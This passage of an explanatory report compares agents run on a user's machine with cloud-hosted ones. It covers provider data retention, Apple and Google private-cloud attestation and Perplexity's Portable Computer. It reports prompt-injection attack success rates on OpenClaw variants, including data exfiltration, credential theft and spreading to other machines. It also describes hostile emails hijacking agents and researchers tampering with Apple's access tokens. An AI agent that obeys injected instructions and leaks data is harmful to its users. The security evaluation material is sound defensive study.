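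Local software can also be easier to inspect. Anthropic notes that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep a version they trust, while a remote tool can change after the user has approved it. Central updates could introduce new flaws as quickly as they fix existing ones.

Products that run on the user's computer don't always give the user this control. Pluto Security saw Anthropic's servers turn on screen control in the desktop version of Cowork without a program update. The user still had to grant permission for each application, but Anthropic decided whether the feature was available. An open-source agent gives its owner more control, but the owner is also responsible for updates and network rules.

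A cloud desktop is probably safer for most people if the agent would have the same accounts in either place, because it keeps their files and home network out of the agent's reach without any work from them. Someone who can maintain a virtual machine, restrict its network access from outside the machine and give the agent separate accounts can get much of the same protection at home, without storing sessions alongside those of many other customers.

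### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same agent, with the same model and attacks, on both a hosted machine and a user's own. The closest is *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which ran 205 test cases on six versions of OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded in 19%, 50% and 55% of cases on the three local versions, and in 16%, 30% and 41% on the three cloud versions. The cloud average is about 12 percentage points lower, but the versions used different models and software, either of which could explain the gap.

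KimiClaw, a cloud version of OpenClaw, and the original were both tested with the Kimi K2.5 model, and the results don't favour either cloud or local hosting. Attacks that tried to spread to other machines succeeded 67% of the time on KimiClaw and 8% on OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded less often on KimiClaw when they tried to send data out (0%, compared with 20% on OpenClaw) or obtain credentials (14%, compared with 29%). Each category had only about 16 cases on average, and KimiClaw's website also blocks some messages that contain sensitive terms.

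The test counts how often an agent carries out a dangerous action, not how well the machine contains the harm. Reading a password file therefore scores the same on an empty disposable machine as on somebody's laptop, even though it would do far more harm on the laptop.

A better experiment would keep the agent, model, software version and attacks the same and vary only the machine and the accounts signed in on it. Researchers could test a typical home desktop and a hosted machine, each first with only a test mailbox and then with a dozen test accounts. They would add decoy files to the desktop and decoy devices to its network. For every attack, they would record whether the agent followed it, what the attack reached, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether the stolen access still worked after the user shut the machine down.

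If the rule is right, the agent should follow attacks about equally often on the personal machine and the cloud desktop. Only the personal machine should lose local files or expose the home network. Damage to accounts should depend on which accounts are signed in, not on the machine, so a clear difference in account damage between machines with the same sign-ins would count against the rule. Researchers would need about 435 attempts on each machine to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%.

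The laboratory experiment leaves out the user's own choices, which may matter more than where the agent runs. In a second experiment, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a hosted or a local agent for several months and let them decide which accounts to connect. If people with hosted agents connected only the two or three accounts they needed, hosting would in practice protect most of their other accounts.

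## What the provider sees, and what local models give up

When an agent runs on the user's own machine but its model is in the cloud, the provider still receives much of what the agent sees, because the harness has to send the model whatever it needs to choose the next action.

### From the user's screen to the provider

Suppose a local agent with a cloud model looks for the invitation to York. The mailbox screenshot it sends to the provider shows the invitation and the senders and subject lines of the other messages on the screen. If the agent lists a folder to find somewhere to save the ticket, the name of every file in it goes to the provider. If it opens last month's expense claim to copy the format, the claim goes too, but the contents of files it never opens stay on the disk.

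A screenshot can also start uploading before the user sends the message, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*.

With a hosted agent, the provider also stores the remote browser's cookies, open sessions and downloads. OpenAI's former ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the remote browser, so it did not record passwords the user typed during that time. OpenAI still advised users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

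A connector can give the provider more data than the user's tasks use. According to OpenAI's help centre, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), ChatGPT may create an indexed copy of the content and keep it synchronized when a user connects Gmail, Calendar or Drive. A user who connects Gmail to find one invitation may therefore give OpenAI a copy of many other messages, wherever the agent runs.

### What OpenAI keeps

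OpenAI's retention periods differ by product. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's own help page, and the other rows come from a summary of OpenAI's documents by the security company Magic Mirror Security. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser.

| Data | When OpenAI removes it |
|---|---|
| Regular chats | after the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy applies |
| ChatGPT agent's screenshots and action logs | within 90 days of the user deleting the chat |
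| Content of web pages read in Atlas | as soon as ChatGPT has summarized it |
| Atlas's summaries of those pages | after up to 7 days |
| Data that business customers delete | within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it |

The second row describes a product that ChatGPT Work has replaced. OpenAI explains Work's storage separately, so the current terms may differ. Under the older rule, deleting an email did not delete the agent's screenshot of it. The user also had to delete the chat, and OpenAI accumulated screenshots from users who never did.

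Users can opt out of some of the ways AI providers store and use their chats, so *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is too sweeping when it says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all store chats and use them to improve their models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" and a second switch, off by default, that allows training on the pages a user browses.

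Such terms limit what a company may do with data it can read. Anthropic, for example, used its own records to calculate how often Claude Code users approve requests. A dishonest employee, a break-in or a court order could expose the data even if the company handles it as promised.

### Cloud processing that the operator can't read

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, run the model in a data centre, where it has to process the user's data in readable form. The companies designed the servers to prevent their own staff from seeing that data.

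The main safeguard is attestation, in which a chip in the server measures the running software and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. In Apple's system, the user's device checks this result against a public list of approved software and encrypts its request so that only a matching server can read it. The server answers the request and then erases it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from the server but can't read the request.

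The first version of Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025), Google's internal systems verified the servers and issued a key to those that passed, and the user's device trusted that key. Google published digital fingerprints of its server programs, but outside experts couldn't yet inspect the attestation evidence. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new independent audit, and that devices will be able to check the software before they send data.

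Attestation proves only that a certain program is running on a certain chip. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference talk, there are known attacks on current hardware. Users therefore still have to trust the chip makers and rely on someone to find flaws in the approved software. Both systems have had flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a since-fixed flaw in Apple's server software that could have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's auditor found a timing weakness in the relay that could, under certain conditions, help identify users.

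Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's system from the outside. Each device holds a longer-lived token that shows the device may use the service, and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. The researchers altered these tokens on a Mac and checked whether the server still answered.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Combined tokens from two different Macs | the server answered, although Apple's documents say it checks that they match |
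| Reused a one-time token | it worked between two and five times |
| Blanked the signature on the longer-lived token | the server answered, although the published code contains a check |
| Blanked the whole longer-lived token | the server refused |

None of this exposed anybody's requests, because the missing checks mainly control who may use the service, but it shows that the live system differed from its documentation. Outsiders also can't rebuild Apple's programs from source code to confirm that the two match. The study also found that Apple's devices decide whether to use the cloud without telling the user, send emails there even to summarize them, and offer no setting to use only the local model.

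### Agents on private clouds

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes how Apple is extending its private cloud to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use". Apple still decides which software may run there. For the most sensitive components, attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, so compromising one vendor would not be enough to fake it.

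The protections were to arrive gradually over the summer. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted that users largely had to trust Apple's claims about the new arrangement until the company opened it to outside inspection. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

It is less clear whether Google runs agents this way. Google's announcement of its private cloud, *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025), listed suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings as the first uses and didn't mention operating apps. Gemini can now operate apps on a Pixel 10 to buy groceries, order food and book rides (Singh, 2026, *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*), but users can't assume that the private cloud processes what Gemini reads from their screens.

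Even a perfect private cloud protects the data only while the model is processing it. The cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), describes a hypothetical agent that plans a business dinner. It reads private messages to learn who is free and who has an allergy, then asks an ordinary search engine for a suitable restaurant. If it puts thirty facts about the guests in the query, the search company learns all thirty, even though the private cloud worked as designed. A hostile message could also lead the agent to send data to a stranger. One reader objected that Apple's agents reportedly can't contact the public internet. That would prevent such queries, but an agent that books a table still has to send something to the restaurant.

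Google also plans to let its private cloud keep data between tasks. So far the system has erased everything when a task ends, so a later break-in would expose nothing. Pogorelec reports that the stored data will be encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and that the server will briefly decrypt it for the model to use when needed. This would make an assistant more useful, but anyone who compromised the server during a task could get months of context instead of one request.

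### Perplexity's Portable Computer

An agent whose model runs on the user's own hardware doesn't have to send anything to an AI provider. Perplexity's Portable Computer, released on 25 August 2026, is a packaged version of this setup. The company already sold a hosted agent, Perplexity Computer, which Fortune (2026) compared to "an OpenClaw for everyone else".

*Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Portable Computer needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory or Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 gigabytes. Nvidia lists the DGX Spark at $4,699. The product runs Qwen 3.8 27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or Perplexity's own version of it. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 54 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte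 card only in compressed form. Compression can make a model less accurate, so results from a DGX Spark may not hold on a cheaper machine.

In a demonstration, Perplexity's Portable Computer agent read a folder of tax and investment documents and pointed out unnecessary fees, working entirely on the device. Every task starts locally, and the software asks permission before it sends any step to a stronger model in the cloud. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* that it also asks before sending data to outside tools and blocks unauthorized network connections. Its sandbox is always on, unlike OpenClaw's, and if the sandbox fails to start, the agent doesn't run its tools.

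The permission request gives the user a real choice, but it comes when the local model is struggling and the user wants the result. Approval fatigue can also stop the user from checking which document is about to be uploaded. If the hardest tax form goes to the cloud, an outside provider has it, even though the other forms stayed on the user's machine.

In Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, a Perplexity representative acknowledged that "a fully frontier output is going to almost always be better", but said that some users care more about privacy and price. TechSpot reports that the local model scored 82.6% on Perplexity's own test of 53 office and research tasks, compared with 77.6% and 74.0% for two rival harnesses. With so few tasks, chance could explain the five-point lead, and a comparison of harnesses doesn't show how far the local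 model is behind a cloud model.

Long tasks are a particular weakness. The model nominally accepts about 260,000 tokens (pieces of words), but Perplexity found that it performs poorly beyond 100,000. The harness therefore summarizes older material to stay below that, and each summary can drop an instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's agent.

### Whether small models are easier to hijack

Small downloadable models are likely to be easier to hijack than the leading cloud models. A downloaded model is protected only by the resistance its developer trained into it and the checks in the harness, without the probes and reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their products. Attackers can also download the same model and practise on it undetected for as long as they like, whereas repeated attempts against a cloud service risk detection.

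The test results are more mixed. The models that fell for the fake licence in Zscaler's test included Llama, which anyone can download, and Gemini, which runs in Google's cloud. GPT-5.5 failed every attack run in Hossen's main test, so using a large model doesn't guarantee security either. We can't use these results to estimate how often attacks on Portable Computer would succeed, because its harness and sandbox would also affect the outcome. The Gray Swan attacks would be a suitable test if researchers ran them on the whole product, including the compressed model that fits on a 24-gigabyte card.

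The evidence on reliability is a little more direct. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B was less accurate on the same steps when the task was longer. Qwen 3.8 27B is newer and more than three times as large, so it should do better. But Perplexity's 100,000-token limit suggests that length still causes trouble.

A local model also leaves Willison's "lethal trifecta" in place if the user connects a mailbox, and Portable Computer can connect to Gmail. The mail no longer goes to an AI provider, but a hostile email can still reach the model. Someone who mainly fears theft by email may be safer with a cloud model that better resists such attacks and is connected to few accounts. A local model without a mailbox is better for keeping tax records away from AI companies, if that is the user's main concern.

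### Outages, updates and backups

When a provider's service fails, its hosted agents stop, and so do local agents that use its models. A fully local agent can keep sorting files, although it still needs the internet to book a train. The provider can also change or withdraw the product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, while a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Portable Computer is only partly independent of its provider, because it is available only to Perplexity's paying subscribers, who rely on the company for updates.

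The owner of a local agent takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Shen (2026), in *Rethinking local-first AI assistants*, a post for the chip designer Arm, points out that running the model is now the easy part. An assistant for daily use also has to remember information, search documents and fetch current facts, with clear limits on where the data goes. Each of these parts needs updates, which are easier with Portable Computer's single package than with separately assembled parts. If an office shares one local AI server, requests queue up when many people use it at once and everyone waits, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

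Home hardware isn't necessarily more dependable than a provider's service. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A home machine that breaks once every five years and takes a week to replace is down for about 34 hours a year on average. The totals are similar, but the provider's outages would probably be short and scattered, whereas the home user would lose the agent for a whole week.

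If the machine breaks, the owner may also lose the agent's memory, logs and finished work, so a backup is necessary. If the backup disk stays connected and the agent can write to it, one mistaken command could delete both copies. The owner should therefore unplug the disk after each backup or store the copy under an account the agent can't use.
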